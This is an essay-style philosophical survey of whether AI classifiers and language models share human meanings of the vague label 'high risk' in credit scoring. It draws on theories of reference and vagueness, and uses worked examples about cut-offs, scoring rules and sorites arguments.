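# Whether AI classifiers share human meanings of vague predicates such as "high risk"

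## What it means for a classifier to share the meaning of "high risk"

A classifier is any system that assigns cases to categories. Some are tables of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Others are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can read a description of a case and answer in words. Banks, courts and hospitals use classifiers to sort people by risk, and loan officers, judges and nurses often see the result as a short phrase such as "high risk". They rarely know how the classifier produced the phrase, and they tend to interpret it as they would if a colleague had said it. This is safe only if the phrase means roughly the same thing whether it comes from a classifier or a colleague.

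The phrase "high risk" gives little help in checking whether a classifier shares its meaning, because it doesn't specify what the risk is of or what standard makes it high.

### From application to label

A hypothetical loan applicant has a 25% probability of default. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a United States bank regulator, describes how a card lender would usually assess such a person (the text dates from 2007). A modeller collects old accounts and sorts them into "good" and "bad". The sample normally includes at least 1,000 of each, plus about 750 applicants whom the lender turned down and whose behaviour the modeller has to guess. The modeller then looks for facts that separate the two groups, such as past repayment, current debt or time at the present address, and assigns points to each possible answer.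 A new applicant's points add up to a score, which is the number a classifier computes for a case before the case is labelled.

A score of this kind ranks applicants against each other but does not by itself give a probability of default. Lenders therefore calibrate it by matching each score to how often past applicants with that score defaulted, so that about 25 in every 100 applicants rated at 25% go on to default. Calibration establishes what the number means, but it does not determine whether 25% counts as high risk.

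The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) gives default rates by FICO score, the best-known American credit score, which runs from 300 to 850 with higher scores for safer borrowers. Among borrowers who opened accounts between October 2000 and April 2001, 28.4% of those scoring 520 to 559 defaulted within the two-year window, compared with 22.5% of those scoring 560 to 599. The applicant, with a 25% chance of default, would have scored somewhere near 560. These figures are old, and the FDIC warns that the odds of default at a given score vary from bank to bank, even where higher scores still mean safer borrowers.

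The lender then sets a cut-off, the score at which the label changes. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on a default. At default probability p, the expected profit is 1,000(1 − p) − 4,000p, which is positive only when p is below 20%. The lender sets the cut-off at the score that corresponds to 20%, so an applicant with a 25% chance of default is labeled "high risk". A second lender, who would recover more after a default and so lose only $2,000, breaks even at 33% and accepts the same applicant, even though both lenders agree on the probability of default. In practice, banks also include marketing and servicing costs, and according to the FDIC they commonly move the cut-off later to hold losses at a target, so an applicant's label can change without any change in the applicant.

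A language model may output "high risk" without showing a score or cut-off. Researchers then have to infer the boundary by changing the case a little at a time and noting when the label changes.

### Borderline cases and the sorites argument

"High risk" is a vague predicate, which means it has clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases between them. In a borderline case, competent speakers who know all the relevant facts neither clearly apply the word nor clearly withhold it. The standard example is a man who is 180 cm tall, because measuring him again will not settle whether he is tall.

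Doubt about what an applicant will do is easy to confuse with doubt about what counts as "high risk." A loan officer does not know whether the applicant will default, and more data might reduce that doubt. She may also be unsure whether a 25% chance of default counts as high, and no data about the applicant will help with that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the difference with a boy who looks as if he might be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index, then consult a chart, and each method settles some doubts. If no possible method of inquiry could settle a doubt, it comes from the concept of obesity rather than the measurements.

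Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) treats "harmful" as ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and "tall" as vague because it has one meaning with no definite boundary. "Harmful" is still vague after a reader has settled on emotional harm, because it is unclear how much emotional harm is enough. "High risk" is both ambiguous and vague, because the reader must work out which risk is meant and then how much of it counts as high.

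Vague words are tolerant. If one is true of a case, it seems to stay true when the case changes very slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), last revised in 2025, shows how tolerance leads to absurdity whenever three conditions hold: the cases line up along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours differ only slightly, and the word is true of the first case and false of the last. Default risk meets all three. In the Federal Reserve's figures 41% of borrowers in the lowest FICO band defaulted, and 1% of those in the highest, so the argument can run between these two numbers:

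- An applicant with a 41% probability of default is high risk.
- If an applicant at 41% is high risk, so is an applicant at 40%.
- If an applicant at 40% is high risk, so is an applicant at 39%.
- And so on, down to: if an applicant at 2% is high risk, so is an applicant at 1%.
- Therefore an applicant at 1% is high risk.

The conclusion is plainly false, although no single step looks wrong. The 25% applicant comes after sixteen of the forty steps. If we start from the other end, the same reasoning implies that nobody at 41% is high risk either.

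A loan officer taken through the forty-one cases one by one would have to stop somewhere, and would find it hard to defend where she stopped. The first lender's software always stops at 20%. Philosophers disagree about whether a fixed cutoff like this distorts the meaning of "high risk" or marks a boundary the term already had. They also doubt that the sorites paradox should define vagueness, and borderline cases are a safer criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the paradox is at best a temporary symptom of vagueness, because "old" and "rich" would still be vague if someone solved it.

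The borderline region has unclear edges of its own. Speakers are no more certain where "clearly high risk" ends and "borderline" begins than they are where "high risk" ends. *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences* (Cremers and Kalvelyte, 2024) lists this higher-order vagueness as one of three commonly accepted marks of a vague term, along with borderline cases and the sorites paradox. Adding a "medium risk" category therefore does not remove the difficulty, because it replaces one sharp line with two.

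We can measure how use of a vague word changes along its underlying scale. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) credits the mathematician Émile Borel with proposing in 1907 to replace the single step of a fixed threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. In Égré's illustration for "tall", the threshold varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the chance that "tall" applies is 50% at 180 cm, about 84% at 185 cm and about 16% at 175 cm. The observed counterpart is an application curve, which shows the share of judgements that apply a word at each value of the scale.

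In a closely related study, Cremers and Kalvelyte gave each of 295 people recruited online one adjective and eight items with their measurements, and asked them to set a slider for how well the adjective applied to each item. The slider recorded degrees of applicability, so the data are not quite counts of yes and no answers. For words like "tall", they found no point on the scale beyond which everyone agreed that the word applied. Even for "full", which has a natural end point, the ratings did not jump cleanly from not applying to applying.

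### Same cases or same property

Whether a classifier shares the human meaning of "high risk" depends on whether the classifier and humans apply the phrase to the same cases, and whether the phrase refers to the same property in both uses. The second question is about reference, the relation between a word or label and the thing in the world it stands for.

Two clerks can mark the same files "high risk" without meaning the same thing by it. One uses the phrase for people he thinks likely to default. The other picked it up as office slang and uses it only to mean people who rent their homes. In their town, all the renters and none of the owners happen to be likely to default, so for years the clerks mark exactly the same files. Then an employer brings in two hundred well-paid tenants who are unlikely to default, and only the second clerk marks their files.

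Now suppose both clerks mean "likely to default", by the same standard, but one of them works from a credit file that contains a stranger's missed payments. Such mix-ups can happen. The Federal Reserve notes that Social Security numbers are sometimes missing or wrong, so credit agencies must use their own rules to match reports to people. The clerks now label the applicant differently because one of them is mistaken about the applicant, even though they still mean the same thing.

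The cases are harder to tell apart if the second clerk is replaced with a classifier, since a clerk can explain what he meant. If a classifier trained on that town's defaults has come to rely on whether applicants rent, its label could stand for renting, or it could stand for default and often be wrong about the newcomers. The classifier behaves the same way on both readings. Cappelen and Dever (2024) discuss this problem in *Making AI Intelligible*, using a fictional credit system called SmartCredit.

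Even a simple difference in cut-off is hard to classify as either a difference in meaning or a disagreement between people who share a meaning. If "high risk" means "above 20%" at one bank and "above 33%" at another, the banks' labels pick out different properties. But two fluent speakers can disagree about whether a man of 180 cm is tall without anyone concluding that they speak different languages, and Égré describes vague words as permitting this kind of disagreement. How much disagreement "high risk" permits depends partly on facts about speakers.

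### Four places where meanings can part

A classifier's "high risk" label can differ from a reader's understanding of it in the outcome, the comparison class, the cut-off or the treatment of borderline cases. These four categories are a provisional way to organize the evidence, not an established result.

The outcome is the event whose risk is being judged. The FDIC points out that lenders define a "bad" account differently, especially when some lend to safe borrowers and others to risky ones. Lenders to safe borrowers often count an account as bad when a payment is 90 days late, which is much less serious than a loan that is never repaid. A reader may therefore worry much less about a 25% chance of the first than a 25% chance of the second. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), on risk tools in criminal justice, finds that definitions of recidivism also vary. Measurement theorists distinguish the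 construct, the thing one wants to know about, from the procedure used to measure it, and *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) uses that distinction to look for mismatches between the two. Accurate prediction does not remove such a mismatch. One can judge a measure of creditworthiness by how well it predicts default, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) cautions that a valid measure requires more than predictive accuracy.

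"High" also needs a comparison class, the group against which a case counts as high or low. In the Federal Reserve's 2007 report, only 15% of Americans with a credit score had one below 600, so the 25% applicant looks risky among all scored consumers. The same applicant would look fairly safe among the customers of a lender that specialises in people with scores under 520, where the default rate was 41%. If a classifier is built on one of these groups and a reader has the other in mind, the reader will misinterpret the "high risk" label even when the calculations are correct. Naming the class helps but does not make the word precise, since even "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" has borderline cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

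A lender may also set the cut-off for "high" at the point where lending stops being profitable, as in the example above, while a reader may take "high" to describe how bad the odds are. Announcing the cut-off does not change the word's ordinary meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Listeners who know about the stipulation treat it as a special use for a special purpose, which other listeners have no reason to do.

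Finally, people treat borderline cases differently from clear ones. They hesitate, hedge, and disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers. A classifier with a single cut-off gives an applicant just inside the line the same label as one at 90%, so the reader doesn't see the doubt that a colleague would have expressed. Some lenders preserve part of that doubt by using what the FDIC describes as cut-off bands, ranges of scores within which a person reviews the application further. The bands still have sharp edges, and reviewers can differ too. The Federal Reserve notes that loan officers' differing experience can lead them to weigh different factors, so a classifier that matched one officer perfectly might disagree with another.

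The available evidence covers these four places unevenly. Surveys can trace the human application curve, and experiments can trace a language model's. Comparing the two curves shows differences in cut-off and in the handling of borderline cases, and also in comparison class if the researchers vary the group. But matching curves would not establish that the two uses pick out the same property, as the clerks show. Theories of reference address what would make the property the same, but whether a particular bank's system meets their conditions is a separate factual question. Theories of vagueness address whether a sharp cut-off misrepresents the word. Records of deployed systems are the only evidence here about real decisions. They can show which outcome a developer chose, where the cut-off lies and how often people with the label went on to default, but they seldom show what the loan officer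 took "high risk" to mean.

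## Theories of reference: what ties a machine's label to a property

Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or a state of mind mean what it does. If "high risk" in a loan officer's note is about default, a metasemantic theory has to explain why, perhaps by appeal to what the officer intended or to a history that connects the phrase with people who failed to repay. A colleague who reads the note can ignore such theories because they both learned the phrase in much the same way, but she can't assume that a classifier learned it that way.

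In their book, first published in 2021, Cappelen and Dever use the example of SmartCredit, a neural network (a program with many numerical settings that change as it processes examples). SmartCredit labels a customer called Lucie "high risk", and they ask what would make this output mean that Lucie is high risk. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing the book in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, describes it as building on the premise that such outputs seem to have the same content as the corresponding human sentences. Some philosophers think this appearance is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's sentences have only the meaning that readers give them.

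### Kripke's account of names

Cappelen and Dever take their model from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that what a name refers to depends on its history, not on what its user knows. Someone first attaches the name to a person or thing, for instance by pointing at a baby and naming it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and each later use refers to whatever was originally named.

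Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give an example in which a speaker's beliefs would pick out the wrong person. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, whereas he would be saying something true about Gödel if his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his beliefs.

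The account also covers words for kinds of thing. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water", yet each population's word referred to the liquid on its own planet. Samples of the liquid fixed the reference, and their chemistry determined what else counted as the same substance. Borrowers with a 41% chance of default and borrowers with a 25% chance share no hidden structure that would determine where "high risk" begins and ends, so examples do less to fix the reference of "high risk" than of "water", no matter who chooses them.

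Kripke added that someone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he has started a new chain. SmartCredit has never pointed at a borrower, and it is hard to see how it could intend to keep using "high risk" as people do. Inside the network, the label may be only the number 1. On Kripke's account as it stands, the output has no reference.

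### Training in place of naming

Cappelen and Dever respond by treating Kripke's account as the human version of a more general one. People happen to anchor words by pointing and intending, and another kind of system might do it differently. They propose that training on labelled cases anchors SmartCredit's labels.

The programmers supply records of past borrowers with the correct answer attached to each. The network produces a number for each borrower, and the training program adjusts the network's settings to bring that number closer to the answer. After many rounds, the outputs depend on whatever distinguished the borrowers who were given the label from the rest. The network processes Lucie's record with settings that those earlier borrowers shaped, so on this proposal its output is about the property that the label marked in them. SmartCredit doesn't need any idea of what a loan is, just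 as Luke didn't need a true belief about Peano to refer to him.

Much then depends on what the labels recorded, which changes between chapters in the book's example. In the first chapter, SmartCredit learns from the scores that human assessors gave to earlier applicants. In the fifth, it learns from which borrowers defaulted. These two sets of labels record different properties. Suppose the assessors distrusted self-employed people, who in fact repaid as reliably as anyone else. A network that learned from the assessors would rate the self-employed as risky, and it would be right about the property behind its labels, which is roughly "the assessors would have scored this person badly". A network that learned from defaults would be mistaken if it gave the same rating. The difference matters in practice because developers of real scores have sometimes used a substitute for the outcome they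 cared about.

The training labels record only who defaulted and who repaid. Training on them pushes the network's output for the applicant with a 25% chance of default towards 0.25, but, like calibration, it doesn't determine whether 25% counts as "high". If training ties the output to a property, that property is a probability of default, and the lender's cut-off sets the boundary of "high".

Human assessors could supply the missing cut-off, since someone who writes "high risk" on a file has judged both the risk and whether it counts as high. A network trained on their verdicts would learn their cut-off as well as their prejudices.

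### Pat's borrowers

Real training files contain errors, and Cappelen and Dever test their proposal with a case in which someone named Pat mislabels three borrowers. Suppose all three are safe and Pat marks them as high risk. Then no ordinary property belongs to every borrower with that label. Hardly anyone would accept that SmartCredit's "high risk" therefore means "high risk, or one of these three people". Similarly, a child whose picture book has one goose captioned "duck" still comes to mean duck by the word.

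There are two ways to avoid the odd result. One could hold that the label refers to whatever property best fits the labelled cases as a whole, so that three errors among several thousand make no difference, or that it refers to the property Pat was trying to mark. Both rules give the same result with three errors, but not if Pat has misunderstood the job and marks every self-employed borrower. The label then refers to self-employment under the first rule and to high risk under the second.

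Pat also invents borrowers. A theory that requires contact with real instances seems too strict, because it would imply that a network trained only on invented people, none of whom ever borrowed or defaulted, refers to nothing. Trainee loan officers learn from made-up case studies, and no one concludes that they finish the course without a concept of a risky borrower.

Trainees, though, already speak the language the case studies are written in. The network does not, so any connection between its output and real risk depends on Pat, who learned the phrase from other people and made the fictional borrowers resemble real ones. Pat's understanding is then part of what gives the output its meaning. This conclusion is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that training fixes what the label refers to, because the account still relies on the intentions of the person who prepared the data, even though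 it attributes none to the machine.

### The bitcoin speculators and the choice of penalty

Which property best fits a network's outputs can depend on how we add up its errors. In another of Cappelen and Dever's cases, the two candidate properties are being high risk and speculating in bitcoin. If nearly all the risky borrowers in a training file are speculators, and nearly all the speculators are risky, training has connected the label with both properties. Cappelen and Dever find that two standard measures of error, the Brier score and log-loss, can favour different properties.

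Both treat the network's output p as the probability that the label applies. For a borrower who truly is high risk, the Brier penalty is (1 − p)² and the log-loss penalty is −ln p. For a borrower who is not, the penalties are p² and −ln(1 − p). Suppose the network gives a very low output to someone who is in fact high risk:

| Output for a truly high-risk borrower | Brier penalty | Log-loss penalty |
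|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 4.605 |
| 0.001 | 0.998001 | 6.908 |

The Brier column has one term per case, as in Cappelen and Dever's printed formula. Their worked example adds a second term for the "not high risk" category, which doubles the figures to 1.9602 and 1.996002. Doubling every penalty does not change any comparison between properties.

Both outputs are badly wrong, but 0.001 is the more confident error. Its Brier penalty is less than 2% higher than the other output's, but its log-loss penalty is 50% higher. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, whereas log-loss grows without limit as the output approaches zero, so under log-loss a single confident error can outweigh many mild ones.

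The choice of scoring rule can change which meaning of a label best fits a network's outputs. Suppose "likely to default" and "speculates in bitcoin" apply to the same people, except for four borrowers. Three of them speculate in bitcoin but are unlikely to default, and the network gives each an output of 0.2. The fourth is likely to default but owns no bitcoin, and the network gives her 0.001. If "high risk" means "likely to default", the network was roughly right about the three speculators and badly wrong about the fourth borrower, for a total Brier penalty of 1.118. If it means "speculates in bitcoin", the network was wrong about the three speculators and right about the fourth borrower, for a total of 1.920. The Brier score therefore favours default, but log-loss favours bitcoin, with totals of 7.577 for default and 4.829 for bitcoin.

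The network and its outputs are identical in both calculations, so if best fit determines reference, the choice between two textbook formulas alone changes what the label refers to. A defender of the proposal could say that the right formula is the one the programmers used in training, since it shaped the network's settings. This gives each network a definite answer, but it also means that two banks with the same borrowers and labels could mean different things by "high risk" because their programmers preferred different formulas. Few loan officers would accept that as a difference in meaning.

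### Choosing the theory that gives people more knowledge

Cappelen and Dever's more general rule is to prefer the theory of reference on which interpreters come to know the most. They adapt it from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who suggested that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one on which the speaker knows the most. Since SmartCredit may not be able to know anything, they count the knowledge of the people who use its outputs.

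Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, use similar reasoning to explain why chains of use determine what human names refer to. People use names to pass on information about distant individuals whom they track imperfectly, and a chain does this better than a description would. For example, a teacher can correct Luke's belief about Peano because both are already talking about the same man.

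How the rule applies to a credit label is less clear. Suppose SmartCredit flags 100 applicants, all of whom speculate in bitcoin and 80 of whom are likely to default. All 100 outputs are true if the label means "speculates in bitcoin", but only 80 are true if it means "likely to default". However, a loan officer who reads "high risk" forms beliefs about default, and her decision depends on whether the applicant will default. Reading the label as "likely to default" therefore gives her more knowledge she can use, provided that a source that is wrong one time in five can give knowledge at all, which many philosophers would deny. Applying the rule requires first deciding how reliable a source has to be and whose questions count, since a researcher studying bitcoin might want the label to mean "speculates in bitcoin".

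Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the rule at a more basic level. They agree that people should interpret a language model's output in whatever way helps them learn the most. But they regard this as advice about a useful pretence, and they see no clear reason to conclude that the most useful interpretation is what the output means. The objection is strong, because a fortune-teller's client might learn most by interpreting the cards as a comment on her worries, even though the cards are not about her.

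### Finite training and unlimited rules

Any training file is finite, and Kripke drew a problem about finite evidence from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they fit equally well with a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. We can't tell from her past answers which rule she was following. Kripke's sceptic argues that we can't tell from her dispositions either, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and a list of the answers she would give doesn't distinguish her mistakes from correct uses of the rule.

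The same difficulty arises for credit. Suppose nobody in the training file earned more than $400,000 a year. The labels then fit both "likely to default" and "likely to default, or earning more than $400,000". If the network flags a surgeon who earns more than that and has no debts, it may have made a mistake about default, or it may have correctly applied the second property. Adding rich borrowers to the file would remove this alternative but leave countless others, based on whatever cases the new file lacked.

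Engineers have an advantage over someone studying a human speaker, because they can compute the network's output for any record, including the surgeon's application. But to judge whether that output is an error, they need a standard from outside the network, such as the purpose for which the bank bought it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the related point that any set of sounds or marks in a language has infinitely many possible interpretations, so something other than the sounds or marks must select one. They think speakers' intentions and a community's conventions do this together.

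Kripke's problem applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that classifiers in particular fail to share human meanings. In the answer Kripke found in Wittgenstein, members of a community say that someone means addition when her answers agree with theirs, and they correct her when her answers don't. If the same holds for a classifier, sharing a meaning depends partly on continued agreement and correction. Agreement about borrowers unlike any in the training data is then better evidence of a shared meaning than agreement about familiar ones.

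### Content that no human phrase expresses

So far the candidates for what "high risk" refers to have all been properties that people can name. In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever don't assume that it must refer to such a property. They stress that when a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the output may not mean that Lucie is high risk, since the system could be using human words to express contents of its own.

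Cappelen and Dever imagine a community where average lifespans are falling for no known reason. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, court rulings and traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to its instances, which are some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. No human category covers all three. Cappelen and Dever call such content alien. A credit network might likewise group borrowers by a spending pattern that no banker has noticed and no phrase describes.

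People could deal with alien content by finding a human content that is similar to it or overlaps with it, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. A bank does something like this if it observes that most flagged borrowers default and then treats the flag as meaning "likely to default". The approximation may work well for years, then fail when the spending pattern no longer correlates with default.

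The alternative is integration, in which people acquire the system's category. They could introduce a word, "gloobish", and define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but adds nothing to quoting the system. Similarly, if a bank defined "high risk" as "flagged by SmartCredit", SmartCredit could never be wrong about who was high risk, and the loan officer would learn nothing about repayment from the label.

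For people to adopt the category, "gloobish" would have to refer to the feature itself, as "beech" refers to beeches even when the speaker must rely on experts to tell them from elms. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can rely on a machine in this way, because deferring to an expert may involve respecting the expert's knowledge, and a network may have none.

Even if meaning works very differently in machines, whatever gives a machine's output its meaning must be able to do what meaning does, such as making the output true in some situations and false in others. Cappelen and Dever make this point by comparing meaning with a recession, which is a kind of slowdown in economic growth. A society without banks or jobs could have a recession if its barter slowed down, but a recession could not consist of everybody needing a haircut. They use the comparison to answer an imagined Alex,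 who thinks clusters of quartz give rocks their meanings and therefore claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing.

SmartCredit does better than the rock on this test, since its outputs vary with facts about borrowers and people use them to guide decisions. But the test rules out little, because "likely to default" and "speculates in bitcoin" both pass it.

### Meaning that comes from users or designers

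Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs have no content of their own, whether familiar or alien. In their view, words have meaning only through the intentions and related attitudes of whoever produces them, and language models lack the required attitudes.

They support the claim about intentions with an example. A speaker called Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that kind of bat. Most people still judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must have helped to determine what she said.

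A speaker's intentions also determine the comparison class, which matters more for "high risk". When Sita says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, is quite tall, her statement is true if she means tall for his age and false if she means tall for a human being. Likewise, a 25% chance of default is high or low depending on the group used for comparison. If a classifier intends no particular group, nothing about the classifier determines which one applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for cases in which a model takes the comparison class from the user's prompt, so a bank could supply it by asking how an applicant compares with its other card customers.

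Their case against attitudes in language models is more mixed. A language model breaks text into fragments called tokens and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. They object that "bat" receives the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to equipment, but this is true only when the text enters the model. The later layers of current models combine each token's vector with those of the words around it, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. They are more convincing when they point out that vectors are open to many interpretations, and that the same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans without changing how it works.

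Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example of Putnam's to explain why language models' outputs seem meaningful. An ant crawling in the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence, and a passer-by automatically reads it as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, and they think the models' outputs have only this. If they are right, and the point extends to credit scoring, "high risk" on Lucie's file means whatever the loan officer takes it to mean. The officer can still learn from the label if people who receive it tend to default.

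The view that a label means only what its users take it to mean suits a table of points, which nobody supposes to have intentions, but it has trouble explaining misreading. Suppose the bank's documentation defines the outcome as a payment 90 days late, and a new loan officer thinks the label is about loans that are never repaid. Her manager would say that she got it wrong, but on this view she has only given the label another meaning.

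The manager's reaction makes sense if the label has derived meaning, which comes from the people who designed or issued it. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2024 that language models' outputs similarly derive their meaning from their training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy is meaningful because the copier preserves the original's meaning, and that a language model has no comparable sensitivity to meaning.

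Their reply is less convincing for a credit label. The bank decides in advance what "high risk" will stand for, and the network affects only which files get the label. If the bank defined the label in terms of default, it is about default even when the classifier has come to rely on whether applicants rent, and it is false of tenants who are unlikely to default. It is harder to determine what "high risk" refers to when a language model writes it in a summary of an application, because often nobody at the bank has defined the phrase.

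### Reference inherited from text

Mandelkern and Linzen offer an account that needs no such definition. They think standard externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's head help to fix what her words refer to, may already cover language models. Cappelen and Dever disagree, and in their book they complain of "crippling anthropocentric biases" in the existing theories. Sceptics object that a model can't learn what words stand for from text, which is only a series of shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people produced those words, and that their use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Unlike the ants in the sand, Luke joined this history by reading one sentence, and a language model may join it by training on the same sentence.

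Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. He learns to send sensible messages, including "Get me out of here!". Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things in the outside world, although he has never encountered any of them. So a lack of contact with the world can't disqualify a language model's words from referring.

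Mandelkern and Linzen's central question is whether a model belongs to a speech community, and they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They leave open whether belonging requires an intention to use words as the community does. If it does, they think the intention must be minimal, since young children refer to things without being able to explain what a word or a community is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention to speak English would not be enough, because it doesn't determine which of two kinds of bat, or which of two comparison classes, a speaker means.

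Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same sentences as English in the same statistical patterns but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same settings and outputs as one trained on English. They use this case to argue against Lederman and Mahowald, who hold that models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The case does little to undermine Mandelkern and Linzen's view. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth can likewise have the same beliefs about "water" but refer to different liquids, and externalists take this to show that reference depends on history.

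Names, such as "Lucie" in "Lucie is high risk", cause a further difficulty. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote a principle from Cappelen and Dever's book that a system can refer to whatever is the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. By this principle, if most of the training text containing the name "Muhammad" is about the boxer Muhammad Ali, a language model that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. A natural repair is to give the applicant's details, which the bank supplies with the request, more weight than the training text.

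A similar repair only partly works for "high risk". Bankers, cardiologists and insurers all use the phrase, but for different outcomes and by different standards, and the training data may include texts from all of them. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that membership of many speech communities could make a model's reference highly indeterminate, and they add that people face the same problem on a smaller scale. A prompt about a loan application narrows the outcome to something like default but doesn't fix the cut-off. With "beech", an ordinary speaker can rely on botanists, who agree about which trees are beeches. Lenders don't agree on a figure at which risk becomes high, so even a model that inherited the phrase perfectly from their texts would not inherit an exact boundary. If the model always switched to "high risk" at 24%, something other than the history of the words would have to explain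 that cut-off.

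## Theories of vagueness: what a sharp cut-off does to a vague word

A bank can justify its 20% cut-off by its profits and losses, but people who say "high risk" in conversation have no such cut-off and would resist drawing one. Beall's *Vague Intensions* traces the difficulty to two things that seem true of any vague word. The word marks a real distinction, which requires a boundary, but very small changes never affect whether it applies, which rules a boundary out. A classifier with a fixed cut-off has the first feature but not the second. Whether its label can still mean what people mean by "high risk" depends on what went wrong in the sorites argument, which moved in forty small steps from an applicant at 41% to one at 1%.

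In *Shifting Sands*, Delia Graff (2000; later Delia Graff Fara) asks three questions about such an argument. Is there a sharp boundary somewhere in the series? If one of the steps is false, why can't we say which? And why were we so ready to accept all of them?

### A boundary that nobody can know

The philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie. On this view, exactly one of the forty steps is false. The applicant with a 25% chance of default is high risk if the boundary is at 22%, but not if it is at 27%. Epistemicists hold that the applicant either is or is not high risk, even though no competent speaker can find out which.

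As Graff explains the view, we know what our own words mean inexactly, as an observer knows the size of a crowd in a stadium. We know enough about "tall man" to be sure that it applies to a seven-foot man, but not enough to know the minimum height it requires.

If "high risk" really begins at 27%, the bank's cut-off of 20% picks out a different property, and applicants between the two figures are labelled "high risk" when, in ordinary English, they are not. The bank could not establish this error with certainty by surveying speakers, because their answers would show only where they believe the boundary lies. For the same reason, a bank that chose the right figure by luck would never know it was right.

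However, a label with a misplaced cut-off can still express the same concept, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still measures temperature. If a bank used "high risk" in its ordinary sense and offered 20% as an estimate of where high risk begins, its label would have the ordinary meaning and would sometimes be false. But a bank that calculated 20% from its profits cannot use this defence, because it was not estimating how English speakers use the term.

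An obvious objection to epistemicism is that nothing seems able to put the boundary at 27% rather than 26%, since nobody chose it and speakers disagree. Égré reports that epistemicism is controversial because it assumes a fact of the matter where many people see none. Epistemicists reply with claims that are hard to give up. An applicant at 41% is high risk, one at 1% is not, and each applicant in between either is or is not, so somewhere in the line a high-risk applicant stands next to one who isn't. Graff, who also accepts sharp boundaries, makes the same point about her morning coffee, arguing that since a teaspoon would not satisfy her, there must be a least amount that would.

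This shows that a boundary exists if every applicant falls on one side or the other, but it does not explain how our use of the phrase selected that boundary. Graff also objects to Williamson that ignorance accounts for only part of what we experience. It explains why we can't locate the boundary, but not why, when we look at any particular pair of neighbours, we believe that the boundary is not between them.

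### One permissible way to sharpen the phrase

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. He invents a word, "nice", that applies to numbers above 15 and doesn't apply to numbers below 13. The definition doesn't cover 14, so someone who wonders whether 14 is nice isn't missing a fact about that number.

Speakers can fill such a gap. Fine regards this as extending the meaning rather than changing it, provided that whatever was already true or false stays so. Suppose ordinary use leaves open any cut-off for "high risk" from 15% to 35%. The first lender's 20% and the second lender's 33% then complete the meaning in different permissible ways. A third lender who chose 2% would have changed the meaning, because an applicant at 3% clearly isn't high risk.

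Fine's theory, supervaluationism, counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every permissible way of making it completely precise, and false if it is false on all of them. "High risk" is therefore true of the applicant at 41% and false of the one at 1%. For the applicant at 25%, it is true if the cut-off is 20% and false if it is 33%, so in ordinary English it is neither true nor false. The first lender made a decision that the word permits, but did not report something that was already true.

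According to Fine, to assert a sentence is to assert that it is definitely true. On this view, a colleague who writes "high risk" on a file claims that the applicant is high risk wherever one reasonably draws the line. The bank's software prints the same phrase on much weaker grounds, whenever the score falls on the high-risk side of one particular line. A reader can easily miss this difference because the wording is the same.

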